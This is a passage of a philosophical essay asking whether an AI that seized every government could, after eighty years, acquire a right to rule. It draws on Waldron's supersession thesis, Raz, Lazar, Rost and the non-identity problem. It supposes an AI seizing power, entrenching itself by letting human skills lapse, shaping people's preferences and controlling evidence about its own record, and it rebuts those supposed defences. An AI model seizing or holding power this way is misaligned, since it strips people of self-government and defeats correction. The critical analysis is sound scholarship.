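In a dispute about colonialism, Nine has also argued that existing political associations have value. Lea Ypi had argued that colonialism is wrong because it makes people associate on unequal terms. Nine objected that this would allow some settler colonialism to be justified, and proposed to prevent that by giving weight to the associations people already belong to. Her proposal explains what was wrong in year 0, when the AI broke up hundreds of working associations at once. But a critic has pointed out that many of today's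 associations exist because of settler colonialism, so valuing them seems to endorse it. In year 80, the AI could likewise use Nine's proposal to defend its own order, which would by then be the existing one. I think the reply has to be that the ties among the people (their schools, unions, courts and towns) are what deserve protection, and most of those could survive a change of ruler.

In a review of Nine's 2012 book *Global Justice and Territory*, Risse observes that for about five hundred years people have acquired political obligations less through personal ties and vows and more by being born in a certain place. Someone who dislikes the government of one place can at least hope to move to another. An AI that governed the whole world would also remove that option, which would make its right to rule harder to establish.

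### Whether good results can give an AI authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the most promising defence of an AI that governs well. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate if people can better follow the reasons they already have by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement. For example, everybody has reason not to poison their neighbours, and someone who knows little about chemicals will do better by following the safety rules than by guessing. People don't have to consent to the authority or understand how it reached its decision.

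On Raz's theory, an authority's scope can vary from person to person and from question to question. The AI might have authority over a shopkeeper about chemicals but none over a chemist who knows as much as it does, though in this example few such people may exist. Raz also requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding for oneself. Drug doses plainly meet this condition, but how a society should divide its wealth or what its children should learn may well not. So even on Raz's view, the AI could have wide authority over technical questions and little over political ones.

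Lazar thinks good results are never enough to justify power. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) divides the task of justifying power into three parts: what it is for, how its holder exercises it, and who holds it. He argues that the right to govern must come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. "Benevolent, procedurally legitimate authoritarianism remains authoritarian," he writes. His example is the board Facebook set up to review its decisions about what users may post. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures careful, but its power comes from a decision Facebook made alone.

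Lazar allows that a grave emergency can sometimes outweigh the objection to unaccountable power. This could help justify an AI's seizing control to stop a nuclear war, but only while the danger lasted. Rome also limited emergency rule to a short period. The Senate could have a dictator appointed for at most six months, and Rost recounts that Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in 458 BC and resigned after sixteen days. An AI still in power after eighty years cannot plausibly defend its rule as an emergency measure.

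Lazar also imagines a place called Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes forbidden acts impossible. People there don't obey the law, because they are unable to break it, but one can still ask what gives the software's designers the right to decide what is possible. The same question arises if the designers are dead and only the algorithms remain, which is roughly the situation in year 80 of the variant where a company launched the AI. Lazar adds that people give a government at least a minimal endorsement when they could resist it but choose not to. If the AI has made resistance impossible, peace in year 80 is not evidence that people endorse its rule even minimally.

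A follower of Raz can answer that Lazar simply assumes the value of collective self-government. The objection has some force, since Lazar says he cannot defend his view at length. Rost's argument is harder to dismiss because part of it applies even to someone who cares only about results. He sets six conditions for giving an AI a role in government and treats each as necessary. He tests a case far milder than a takeover, in which the AI has limited powers and human institutions authorize it, can override it and must periodically renew it.

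| Condition | What it requires | Rost's limited, authorized AI | The AI in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible basis for authority, such as reasons citizens can assess | Structural failure if human minds cannot follow its reasoning | The same failure, and nobody authorized it |
| Accountability | Openness, answers to a competent body, and sanctions | Fails for now, though technical progress could help | No body can impose sanctions on it |
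| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct it or shut it down | Fails for now, with no proven method for so capable a system | Nobody can remove it |
| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest what it does | Structural failure, because of the gap in ability | The same failure, with no vote to fall back on |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot cope | Structural failure, because success attracts more powers; better design might help | It already controls every level |
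| Resilience | The rest of government can carry on if it fails | Structural failure, because everything hangs on one system; several AIs might help | The same failure, on a world scale |

Rost considers the objection that conditions taken from democratic theory were bound to count against an AI. He replies that they give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability. This shows that the conditions can distinguish between institutions, but not that someone who believes in rule by the competent has to accept them.

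But such a believer needs some way to tell whether the AI is competent, so Rost's doubts about Raz matter here. People can judge an authority by its record only if they can compare that record with what would have happened without that authority. A vastly more capable ruler changes so much that the comparison becomes very difficult, and it can influence the measures people use to judge it. Legislators can check whether a central bank has hit its inflation target, but nobody could check the AI's figures that way if only the AI understood what they left out.

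Time makes this problem worse. By year 80 the AI has a much longer record than in year 1, but almost nobody alive can remember any other government, and the AI may hold most of the evidence about earlier ones. It could give people a comparison by letting a few regions govern themselves, with full access to its medicine and technology, and letting everyone see the results. This would also give the people in those regions back part of the power it took.

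## What changes when people are born under the AI's rule

By year 80 of the running example, nearly everyone the AI governs was born after it took power. That could weaken the case for handing power back in three ways. People may not miss what their grandparents lost. They may have built their lives around the new order. And the people the AI wronged in year 0 may all be dead, which makes it unclear who still has a claim. Any of these changes could happen without the others.

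### How fast the population turns over

Suppose that the same number of people are born every year and that everyone dies at 80. Forty years after the takeover, half the population would have been born since it happened. After 80 years, everyone would have been, though in reality lifespans vary and a few very old survivors would remain. The birth rate affects how quickly this happens but not the final result. If births had fallen by half at the takeover, people born before it would still make up two thirds of the population after 40 years, but they would all be dead after 80.

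Medicine makes a much bigger difference. If the AI ended all deaths in year 0 and births continued at the old rate, the population would be 50 percent larger in year 40 and twice its original size in year 80, and every original victim would still be alive.

| Share of the population | Year 40 | Year 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at the takeover, with 80-year lives | 50% | 0% |
| Adult at the takeover, with 80-year lives | 28% | 0% |
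| Alive at the takeover, with no deaths | 67% | 50% |
| Adult at the takeover, with no deaths | 52% | 39% |

If nobody died, people who were alive at the takeover would make up more than a tenth of the population until year 720 of the AI's rule. So for centuries, an AI that cured ageing could not defend its rule by pointing out that its victims had died. It would have to argue that people who were still alive had lost a claim they once had.

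### Whether people stop missing self-government

Waldron thinks an entitlement can weaken as people's habits and feelings change. He quotes David Hume, who observed that custom makes us fond of what we have long enjoyed, but that we "can easily live without possessions, which we never have enjoy'd". He also draws on the legal theorist Margaret Radin, who argues that most people own a few things they feel are almost part of themselves. As Waldron reads them, both writers count such feelings among the reasons for treating someone's possession of a thing as just.

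Waldron then argues that this attachment can strengthen the claim of even someone who took the thing wrongly. In John Locke's theory of property, people come to own unowned land by working on it, and part of the theory's appeal is that they put something of themselves into the land. The first occupier's attachment deprives nobody else of anything. But Waldron says attachment could hardly strengthen the first occupier's claim if it counted for nothing when a later or wrongful occupier felt it. So over several generations the settlers' case for staying gets stronger, while the dispossessed family's case gets weaker because they must have put their efforts into some other way of living. They may spend their lives campaigning to get the land back, but Waldron thinks wanting a thing back is different from being attached to it through daily use.

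He applies this to Palestinians who became refugees in 1948. He accepts that those who were expelled have a right to some remedy, but he doesn't settle whether they still have a right to return. He thinks the answer depends partly on what role the expectation of living there again plays in the refugees' lives, and that continuing to demand return isn't enough.

This account fits a claim to a farm much better than a claim to a vote. A farmer's claim to a particular field is partly a claim to go on living the life he has built there, and a grandson who has always worked in a city has no such life to protect. Hardly anyone builds a life around voting, so the claim to a vote never depended on being used to it. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. Many had presumably lived quite happily without the vote, but that was no reason to make them wait any longer. Hume is probably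 right that people don't much miss what they have never had, but this doesn't seem to change what others owe them when it comes to basic rights.

By year 80, though, few people will still care about a particular parliament, party or constitution from year 0, which further weakens the case for restoring the old regimes. People will also have lost the skills of running elections and ministries, which is a reason to teach those skills and hand power over slowly.

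Waldron's argument also requires someone whose attachment grows while the victims' attachment declines. In the settler cases, the people who hold the land become attached to it. Here the AI holds the power, and it is doubtful whether an AI can be attached to governing in any sense that matters. Even if it can, that is no more a reason to let it keep power than a dictator's fondness for office is. The people who grow attached to the new order are its subjects, who are also the people who would get the power back.

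### What people have come to rely on

Waldron takes his argument about reliance from the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Bentham held that in matters of property, hardship comes from disappointed expectations, and that people base those expectations on what they know the law provides. Waldron infers that if the law wrongly protects a possession at first, continuing to protect it may eventually become the only right course. Daniel Loewe similarly argues, in the special issue *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, that the legitimate expectations of today's citizens should take precedence over historical claims to get territory back.

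By year 80 people will have married, bought houses, qualified as nurses and saved for old age under the AI's laws. Ending a usurper's rule doesn't require treating all of this as invalid, which would be cruel to the people who relied on it. In *Texas v. White* (1869), the United States Supreme Court treated a state government that had joined the Confederacy as unlawful, but said that the ordinary acts on which peace and good order depend, such as those protecting marriages and transfers of property, should generally stand. An elected government in year 81 could do the same, preserving most of what people had relied on.

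Some people will have relied on the AI itself. They may have had children, or moved to a dangerous coast, because they trusted it to keep the hospitals open and the sea walls standing. But it could keep running both under an elected government, as it could the power grids. Whether the AI may benefit from a dependence it created is a further problem. Bentham also thought that a legislator owes the greatest respect to the expectations he has encouraged. With the AI as legislator, this principle gives it a duty not to wreck its subjects' plans but doesn't establish a right to keep ruling them.

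Returning power also differs from returning land in who bears the loss. A court that returns a farm has to choose between the family that gains it and the family that loses it, but when an AI returns power, the same people get the power and suffer the disruption. They can weigh one against the other, and can vote to have the AI go on administering most things if they prefer that.

### Contentment that the ruler taught

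Suppose that in year 80, 95% of people tell a pollster that they are happy with the AI and don't want elections. The usual objection to treating this as acceptance of its rule is that these are adaptive preferences, meaning preferences that people have formed to fit the options open to them. The social theorist Jon Elster gave the idea its best-known treatment in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox does not notice what is happening to it, so Elster distinguished its case from deliberately training oneself to want what one can get. In a related point about poverty, the economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time learn to be pleased with very little, so their reported satisfaction is a poor guide to how they are doing.

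Unlike people who stop wanting something they can't have, those born under the AI's rule may never have wanted self-government. They may know of it only from history lessons, which the AI writes. Lukas Meyer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* (2003), points out that earlier generations can influence what later ones want and make it harder for them to abandon inherited projects, while later generations can't do the same to earlier ones. Among humans, this influence is limited because parents die and their children can change their minds. An AI that does not die could shape every generation.

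Upbringing alone does not discredit a preference. People who grow up in democracies mostly favour democracy, partly because of their schooling. It seems better to ask whether the AI's schools and media would have made people just as content if it had governed badly. If so, their contentment is no evidence that it governs well. If the schools teach honestly about the takeover, critics can publish and organise, and people still prefer the AI, their preference deserves real weight. Upbringing casts less doubt on dissent, because an education that wholly favoured the AI is unlikely to explain why someone wants a vote.

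Waldron might reply that it doesn't matter where a feeling came from. He says that Palestinian leaders have deliberately kept the refugees' attachment alive, partly by making it hard for many of them to build new lives outside the camps, but he doesn't think this makes the attachment less significant. By the same reasoning, loyalty that the AI deliberately cultivated would still count. I think this is partly right. People who love the AI would suffer if it disappeared overnight, however that love arose, just as someone who loves a house would suffer on losing it. That is a reason to spare them the shock, but it doesn't show that they authorized the AI, or that they would have done so if they had been free to choose something else.

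### People who would not otherwise exist

Suppose a woman called Mara is born in year 20 of the AI's rule. She has a good life, but she thinks the takeover harmed her by denying her a place in a self-governing society. The obvious test is whether she would have been better off without the takeover, but she would never have existed without it.

This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so anything that changes when people conceive, or with whom, changes who is born. Small changes are enough. Meyer cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange may have led to more than a million babies since 1987, most of whom would very likely not exist if neither parent had gone abroad. If an AI seized every government on Earth, it would change when people everywhere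 conceive. Within a year or two, almost all the babies born would be different from the ones who would otherwise have been born.

Lambrecht shows how this threatens redress. The argument has three premises: people have a claim only when a wrong has injured them, an event cannot injure someone who would not exist without it, and everyone now alive owes their existence to some great past injustice. If all three are true, nobody now alive has a claim to redress for that injustice. The problem affects Mara and, by year 80, practically everybody, but not people who had already been conceived in year 0.

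Several philosophers reply that people born later can complain about a more recent wrong. George Sher (2005), in *Transgenerational Compensation*, and Bernard Boxill argue that a wrongdoer who fails to make amends commits a further wrong, one that can harm children who already exist. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations*, Boxill imagines a couple, Tom and Beulah, who come out of slavery. The government neither compensates them nor protects their rights as citizens. They then have a daughter, Eulah, who grows up poor and badly educated because her parents still are. If the government had waited until the year after Eulah's conception to pay her parents what it owed them, she would still have been born, and she would have been better off. So she has her own claim to compensation for what happened to her after that point, separate from any claim she inherits. The same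 reasoning applies to her children and to theirs.

Boxill considers a sceptic who says that this brings the problem back, because nobody can fail to compensate Tom and Beulah for slavery unless slavery happened, and without slavery Eulah would not exist. Boxill replies that compensating two living people for their own enslavement means putting things right starting from their present situation, which doesn't require imagining a world without slavery. Nahshon Perez objects to the argument on a different ground. His *On Compensation and Return* (2011), which criticizes Sher, begins by distinguishing compensation from restitution. In later work, which Boxill quotes, Perez accepts the case for restitution but says that compensation fails because the original wrong is over and the wrongdoers are dead. Boxill answers that new wrongdoers took their place and committed new wrongs. After an AI takeover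 that answer may be unnecessary, since the AI that seized power in year 0 could still be there in year 80.

The argument applies to Mara. The AI owed her parents their votes from the first day of its rule, and it still owed them after she was born. If it had handed back power in year 21, when she was one, she would have grown up in a self-governing society. But the harm is harder to identify than in Eulah's case, because Eulah's parents were poor and Mara's got richer. In *Compensation for Historic Injustices*, Andrew I. Cohen (2009) finds Boxill and Sher's argument convincing as far as it goes, but limits children's claims to the welfare gains that their parents' wrongdoer unjustly denied them. If the AI governed better than any elected government would have, Mara may have no such gains to claim, unless having a say in government is itself part of a person's welfare.

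Meyer avoids comparing Mara's life with a world in which she doesn't exist by using a threshold notion of harm. On this notion, an action can harm people by leaving them below a level that everyone should reach, whether or not they would have existed otherwise. He doesn't think this can be the only kind of harm, because a thief who takes a rich man's new convertible harms him while leaving him far above any sensible threshold. Meyer therefore prefers a disjunctive notion, on which an action harms someone if it leaves them either below the threshold or worse off than they would otherwise have been.

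The second half of that notion doesn't help Mara, for the reason Parfit gave, so her claim depends on where the threshold lies. Meyer favours a standard of having enough, and if that means food, health and education, Mara is well above it. Lambrecht raises the same difficulty about the descendants of Jews who fled pogroms for North America. Many of them now live comfortably, so on a threshold view they would have no claim, which seems wrong. Meyer does include self-determination among the basic rights that present policies may put at risk for future people. If the threshold includes a real share in governing, everyone in year 80 is below it. But then their claim rests mainly on the right to self-government, and the account of harm adds little.

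Lambrecht's own solution relies on claims that come from being wronged rather than from being harmed. It is hard to see, though, how an act in year 0 can wrong someone born in year 20. Lambrecht describes an argument by Rahul Kumar that American slavery treated Black people as an inferior type of person, and so also wronged Black people born later. If the AI seized power because it judged human beings unfit to govern themselves, it judged Mara unfit too, before she was born. If it acted only because the governments of year 0 were about to start a war, its judgement was narrower, and it is harder to see how it applied to her.

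Some philosophers object that a person in Mara's position would gladly have waived her right, because otherwise she would never have existed. Lambrecht replies that the point of a right is that its holder decides whether to waive it, and that people have strong moral reasons not to consent to terrible wrongs against others just because they owe their existence to those wrongs. The second reply is weaker after a takeover with few deaths than after slavery, but the first is equally strong in both cases.

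### Claims that pass from one generation to the next

Mara might instead say that she has inherited her parents' claim. Boxill defends this kind of argument as well as the one about Eulah. He argues that the freed slaves had a right to reparation, that this right was their property even though nobody had paid them, and that property normally passes to heirs. The political philosopher Janna Thompson explained in 2002 why non-identity is no obstacle to such claims. She wrote that descendants' claims depend on their being heirs, "not on their being the particular individuals they are". A woman who would never have been born without a theft from her grandfather can still inherit what the thief owed him.

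People can inherit money in this way, but not votes. What the AI might owe the estates of the dead is therefore a separate matter. If votes were heritable, a woman whose four grandparents had died would have more of them than a neighbour whose grandparents were still alive. The people who could inherit a right to govern are the heirs of deposed monarchs, and few would want to return power to them.

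A nation's right to govern itself can outlast its members, though, without anyone bequeathing it. Thompson treats nations as communities that last for generations and make commitments, such as treaties, which they expect their successors to keep. People who expect that of their successors must in turn accept responsibility for what their predecessors did. On this view the claimant in year 80 is, say, the Danish people, who lost their self-government in year 0 and still exist, rather than Mara as her parents' heir. The claim is against the same AI that took over, so that side of it doesn't depend on a theory of lasting communities.

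Such a claim lasts only as long as the community does. Waldron doubts that this condition is easy to meet. He says that Māori tribes still exist but have an entirely different character from the one they had in the mid-nineteenth century, and that they now have little effect on the lives of many descendants of their former members. His doubt is fair, but a people can survive for a long time without governing itself. Poland ceased to exist as a state in 1795 and did not become independent again until 1918, when there were still Poles to claim a new state even though nobody alive could remember the old one.

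The outcome could be different if the AI mixed populations and taught one language everywhere. By year 80 there might be no distinct Danish people, only a single world people. That people would exist because of the takeover, just as Mara does, so it could not easily complain that the takeover had made it worse off. David Heyd argues in *Legacies of Historical Injustice* that appealing to groups does not avoid the non-identity problem, which seems right at least in this case.

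### A claim that begins at birth

All these replies try to connect Mara with something the AI did before she was born or something it owed her parents, but she may not need that connection. On a common view of democracy, people are entitled to an equal share in choosing their government simply because they have to live under it. When Denmark lets an eighteen-year-old vote, it recognises a claim that each new citizen has from birth and can use on reaching adulthood, rather than passing on a grandparent's vote or repairing an old wrong. If Mara has a claim like that, the AI wrongs her by refusing her a vote in year 38. It does not matter that she would not exist without the takeover, because she would still exist, and would have a vote, if the AI held elections in year 38.

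Claims of this sort do not disappear as generations pass, because each person born under the AI's rule has one. If births are steady and people live 80 years, as many living people have such a claim in year 80 as in year 0, and the total number of people the AI has governed without their authorization has doubled.

Waldron has a good answer in his point that later people may lack what they are entitled to for reasons unrelated to the original wrong. Mara's complaint would be just as strong if everyone on Earth had voted the AI into power in year 0 and it had then abolished elections, or if a second AI that had never wronged anybody before had taken over the office in year 60. Her complaint is about present justice, so it cannot show that the wrong of year 0 is still unrepaired. One can consistently think that supersession has ended every claim based on the seizure and that the AI's rule is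 unjust in year 80.

This saves the supersession thesis, but even if the wrong of the takeover has been superseded, the AI would still have to hold elections. To avoid that conclusion, its defenders would have to deny that people are entitled to a say in how they are governed. Someone who values votes only as protection against bad rulers might deny this and conclude that Mara has no complaint if the AI is reliably good. But on that view, as on the principle that the best governor may rule, little was wrong with the seizure in year 0 except that nobody could yet know how the AI would govern. The difference by year 80 would be the evidence about the AI, and the AI controls most of that evidence.

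Relying only on present justice also limits what Mara can claim. She is entitled to a vote, but not to an apology for what the AI did to her parents or to any money it owed them. Present justice also doesn't settle whether she should vote for a world parliament or a Danish one, and the past may still matter to that question. Lambrecht reports Sanderson's argument that colonial rule violated Indigenous peoples' right to develop their own political institutions, and that their members plausibly still have that right. A Dane and a Peruvian born in year 20 might say the same of their own countries, if they still think of them as theirs, and ask for separate governments instead of the shared one the AI would offer.

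## Changes of circumstance that the wrongdoer brought about

In the waterhole story so far, nobody causes the drought. An AI that had run every government for eighty years would have helped cause almost every change in that time, including those it might cite as reasons for staying in power. So it matters whether a change can still supersede an injustice when the wrongdoer caused it.

### The infants at the waterhole

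Waldron thinks an injustice can be superseded even when the wrongdoer helped bring about the change of circumstances. In his third version of the story, the Fs invade and settle beside the Gs' waterhole. When the drought comes, there is still water in the west. The Fs might have reached it from their old home, but it is too far from the Gs' waterhole. The drought is an accident, but the Fs are stranded only because they invaded. Waldron still holds that the Gs must share their water with the Fs, at least until the Fs can practicably move elsewhere.

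Waldron argues that the changes which end an injustice can include direct results of that same injustice, which people often call "facts on the ground" in disputes about settlements. He grants for the sake of argument that the Fs don't deserve the water because they got themselves into this situation. But many of their infant children would die on the trek west, and those children took no part in the invasion that put them at the wrong waterhole.

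To critics who see this as giving in to force, Waldron replies that the Gs' duty arises from thirst, not from the invasion. A principle that thirsty people may drink also covers people who are thirsty because of a crime, unless there is a good reason to make an exception. He thinks that reason has to come from the particular principle, not from a general dislike of violence. He also accepts the ugly consequence that if one population drives another out of a territory, and the exiles have no real prospect of returning, justice may have to start from the population that is now there, even though the people who organised the expulsion belong on trial. He adds that he is "far from adamant" that his analysis is correct.

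The drought is still partly responsible for the changed circumstances in this story, and a critic could say that supersession needs at least that much bad luck. Truccone-Borgogno (2022), in *The supersession thesis, climate change, and the rights of future people*, considers a case with no bad luck. Two groups, North and South, share 300 units of a resource, which stands for the greenhouse gases that people can safely emit. Each group has three generations. A fair share is 50 units per generation, and a generation needs 25 to meet its basic needs. The North's first generation takes 100, while the South's first generation and both second generations take 50 each. That leaves 50 units for the two third generations to share. He argues that the South's third generation has lost its right to a full 50, because if it used them all, the North's would have nothing to live on.

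Here people caused the whole shortage. Truccone-Borgogno answers that the wrongdoers still caused only part of it, since more would be left if the innocent generations had used less, and he treats those generations' choices as equivalent to a natural disaster. He probably does not need this answer, because even if the Fs had poisoned every other waterhole on the plain themselves, their infants would be just as thirsty and innocent. The Fs would owe the Gs much more, but it would still be wrong for the Gs to let the infants die.

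### Rewarding the wrongdoer

The supersession thesis seems to reward any wrongdoer who can hold out for long enough. This familiar worry is more pressing if the wrongdoer can bring about the circumstances that make its gains just. Waldron calls the problem a moral hazard, a term from insurance for an arrangement that tempts people to behave badly because they won't bear the consequences. His 2004 reply has several steps, and some of them work less well when the wrongdoer is an AI than when the wrongdoers are settlers.

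He first points out that supersession is never guaranteed, so wrongdoers cannot count on being excused. That is true of the Fs, who could not have caused a drought, but an AI in charge of every government could bring about many such changes of circumstance itself.

Waldron then says most settlers don't think they are doing wrong, so the thesis has nothing to offer them. Supersession is a frightening prospect for their victims, and it offers some hope of redemption to people who take part in settlement knowing it is wrong. An AI might well belong to this last group, and so might the planners in the variant where a company launches the takeover. An engineer with a bad conscience could find it easier to go along if she believed her grandchildren would live under a just government as a result.

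Waldron next appeals to the duty to prevent an injustice or reverse it at once, whatever may happen later. An AI that accepted all of his view would therefore never seize power. But the objection was about what wrongdoers will do, and they may accept only the part of his view that suits them.

The most serious version of the worry is that even if the thesis is true, people should refuse to act on it, to discourage the next wrongdoer. Waldron rejects this. He compares it to hanging an innocent man to deter worse crimes, which most theorists of justice would not allow. If justice now requires the Gs to share, then turning the Fs away as a warning to others uses an injustice as a means of deterrence. If acting on the thesis creates a moral hazard, he says, justice requires us to accept it.

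This argument is convincing about the infants, because an innocent person would die for the sake of deterrence. But people could refuse to let an AI go on ruling and still keep every hospital patient alive, so it is less clear who would be in the hanged man's position.

Waldron admits in a footnote that his reply assumes we discover what justice requires and may not "tinker with" it to get a better system overall. Constructivists instead think, roughly, that principles of justice are the ones people would choose to regulate their life together, and anyone choosing principles would want to know how others will behave once the principles are public. Waldron cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen for the case against constructivism and Joshua Cohen for a response.

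Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore, who edited a collection of essays on the thesis, take up the constructivist possibility and suggest judging supersession as part of a public conception of justice. Any plausible conception will probably give somebody an incentive to do wrong, but some give less incentive than others, which can be a reason to prefer them. The choice looks fairly easy for an AI takeover. One possible rule is that whoever provides what people cannot live without may go on governing them. Another is that people may keep what they cannot live without, but whoever seized power may not keep it. The same patients survive under both rules, but only the first gives anyone a reason to seize power and make people dependent.

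Truccone (2025) goes further than he did in his earlier discussion of the 300 units. Answering critics of his book *The Temporal Dimension of Justice* (2024), he says that any acceptable version of the thesis must avoid or at least minimise bad incentives, and that Waldron's does not. In his own version, a wrongdoer who would fall below a decent minimum does not have to give back what was taken or pay for it, but that duty is only dormant and revives when the need has passed. In the meantime the wrongdoer still owes symbolic compensation, and Truccone thinks the reasons for offering it get stronger while material repair is impossible. Since the duty to repair the wrong never disappears, the wrongdoer has much less to gain from waiting.

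That should discourage someone who steals water. It would do less to discourage an AI, because an AI whose duty to step down is dormant while people need it to rule has a reason to keep them dependent. Apologizing publicly every year would be almost no burden to it. To deal with this case, Truccone's version would need to add a duty, owed from the first day, to end that dependence.

### Making itself necessary

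An AI could make people need it without sabotaging anything. Suppose that in year 5 the schools of public administration close because nobody applies. By year 30 the last engineers who ran a power grid are retiring, and nobody has trained replacements because the AI runs the grids better. The national grids have merged into one system, which the AI redesigns every few weeks. By year 80 the AI can truthfully say that millions would die if it stopped.

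The AI may have planned this or merely let it happen. The difference affects how badly it behaved, but it could foresee the result either way. The Fs could not have known that the other waterholes would dry up, whereas an AI clever enough to run the world's grids can work out that people lose skills they don't use. It could have paid students to learn those skills, kept some regions under human management, and written manuals that people could follow.

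International law has a rule for a similar case. Under the articles on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state can sometimes excuse a breach of its obligations by pleading necessity, but not if it contributed to the emergency. The rule denies that state an excuse without requiring anyone to let the emergency continue. Waldron's view is compatible with the same rule, since he allows that a person's own wrongdoing can be the basis of an exception to a principle. Such an exception can't cover the infants in the waterhole story, because they would die if it did, but it could cover a ruler who doesn't need the office.

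People's own choices would cause some of the decline. A student in year 20 who chose music over grid engineering would have done nothing wrong, and Truccone-Borgogno would presumably count thousands of such choices as part of the cause. But choosing a career doesn't give anyone a right to rule, and these students would probably have chosen music because the AI had left them no reason to choose engineering.

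### Who the infants are

The infants are innocent, will die without the water, and cannot get it anywhere else. In year 80 the people in that position are the AI's subjects, such as the woman on dialysis or the child who needs insulin. They have a claim to continued treatment, and since only the AI can provide it, the claim is against the AI, which has to keep the hospitals running. This duty to its subjects is a strange basis for a right to command them.

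Under Truccone-Borgogno's conditions for the loss of a right, the holder must lose it without choosing to and without having done wrong, new rights must replace it, and changed circumstances must explain both the loss and the replacement. The people of year 80 did not choose to lose self-government and did nothing to deserve losing it. In its place they have gained a right to medicine and electricity, but they could hold that right just as well under an elected government. In Truccone-Borgogno's example, the South gives up units that the North needs in order to live, whereas nobody in year 80 needs the AI to have the last word on tax or war.

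The AI corresponds to the adult Fs, except that it isn't stranded. If it handed back power, it could go on working as an administrator. Waldron similarly says that many Israeli settlers hope to expand their options, whereas stranded colonists have to make the best of very few. A successor AI might correspond to the infants. Suppose that the AI of year 0 builds a new model in year 40, hands over every ministry to it and shuts itself down. The new AI seized nothing. If its interests matter, people may owe it electricity and protection from being deleted, much as the Gs owe the infants water. But it can survive without governing, so its innocence doesn't give it a right to govern.

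The AI's defenders have a better reply. Infants need more than water. They also need someone to carry and feed them, so their parents may have to stay too, however wicked they are. If people depend on the AI as infants depend on their parents, that does seem to justify keeping it on for a while. But such parents stay for the children's sake, on terms that suit the children, and only while nobody else can look after them. The people of year 80 are also not infants, since they can discuss who should run their hospitals and can learn to run them.

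### Handing over the hospitals in twenty years

Suppose that in year 80 people elect an assembly, which plans to have human staff running the hospitals, power grids, water and food supply by year 100. The assembly sets budgets and priorities from the start. For the first five years, the AI keeps running these services, opens its records and trains the first staff. Over the next ten, people take over one region at a time, with the AI ready to step in. For the last five, the AI only advises.

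The argument from need does not rule out any of this if everyone continues to get adequate care. Longer waits for patients or two power cuts a year would not change that, since the Fs were allowed to drink the Gs' water because they would otherwise have died, not because it tasted better. Truccone also gives priority only to people below a decent minimum. People might still prefer the shorter waits, and they could vote to slow the handover.

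The argument would block a step that left people without basic care. If deaths rose sharply in the first region transferred, the AI should resume running the hospitals there, and the next region's transfer should wait until the staff had fixed the problems. That would delay the transfer of some hospitals, but it would not be a reason to dissolve the assembly.

Some tasks may always be beyond people. If nobody but the AI can ever design a vaccine within days, the AI should go on designing vaccines after year 100. The assembly could still decide which diseases to tackle first and whom to vaccinate, but it would be in a weak position, like a country that gets all its gas from one supplier, and would not have full control. In this case the argument from need does limit what people can get back.

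But suppose the AI says that it will run the hospitals only if it also rules. G. A. Cohen's lectures *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* discuss an argument of this kind, in which a kidnapper tells a child's parents that children should be with their parents, that they will not get their child back unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay. The parents may have to agree, but the kidnapper can hardly use this argument as a justification, because the kidnapper makes it true that they must pay to get their child back. People might likewise have to let the AI rule to keep the hospitals open, but they would be giving in to a threat, and no change of circumstances would have made the AI's rule just.

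The AI might instead say that people aren't ready to take over its work. In year 80 this is true, and they will need twenty years of training. But they would have been ready by year 20 if their training had begun in year 0, and if it never begins, the AI can still say this in year 180. The time a handover takes can excuse the AI's continued control only if the handover is under way, and only over the work that people have not yet taken on.

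### A new balance of force

Waldron considers another way a wrongdoer might change what is just, one that doesn't depend on anyone's need. He takes it from David Hume's account of property in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume imagines people who grab what they can and defend it. Once it becomes fairly clear who can hold on to what, they all gain if they stop fighting and leave each other's possessions alone. Each person is willing to leave another his goods "provided he will act in the same manner with regard to me". If this convention lasts, what people merely held becomes their property. Hume thinks nothing is just or unjust before there is a convention.

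Waldron adapts this to the land that Israel occupied in 1967. He supposes that between 1949 and 1966 a convention about who owned what had settled there, based on the balance of forces at the time. The war destroyed that balance and weakened the convention. Settlers then take land, unjustly by the old convention, hoping to influence the new one that will emerge when the conflict ends. If they hold the land for long enough, the new convention will probably recognise some of it as theirs. Waldron notes that this differs from his other arguments because the principles of justice change along with the circumstances. The argument also gives the settlers no right to win. Palestinian militants are trying to influence the outcome by force too, and the settlers cannot use this argument to object to their attacks, though one can condemn the attacks on other grounds.

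In an AI takeover, the old convention would be the political order of year 0, with its elections, borders and armies. The AI overturns that order, and by year 80 everyone has long since stopped fighting. A new convention may then seem to have emerged, making the AI the rightful government.

But Hume's convention is an exchange in which each side holds back because the other does. People in year 80 gain something by not resisting the AI, but it is hard to see what the AI gains from their restraint, since they could not hurt it. Hume discussed this situation in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines rational creatures living among human beings but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone feel their resentment. He says humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice, strictly speaking, would not restrain us, and they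 could have no rights or property against us. Our relationship with them would be "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other", which Hume does not count as a society.

After a takeover, human beings would be the weak creatures. On Hume's account, the AI would then do them no injustice, whatever it took from them, but it would not acquire a right to rule them either, because rights come from conventions and the AI and humans could have none between them. The balance-of-forces argument therefore fails when the AI's power is greatest. The argument is stronger if the AI still depends on people, perhaps to mine its metals or repair its power stations. They could then go on strike, and a real bargain might follow, but they would probably demand a share in government as part of it.

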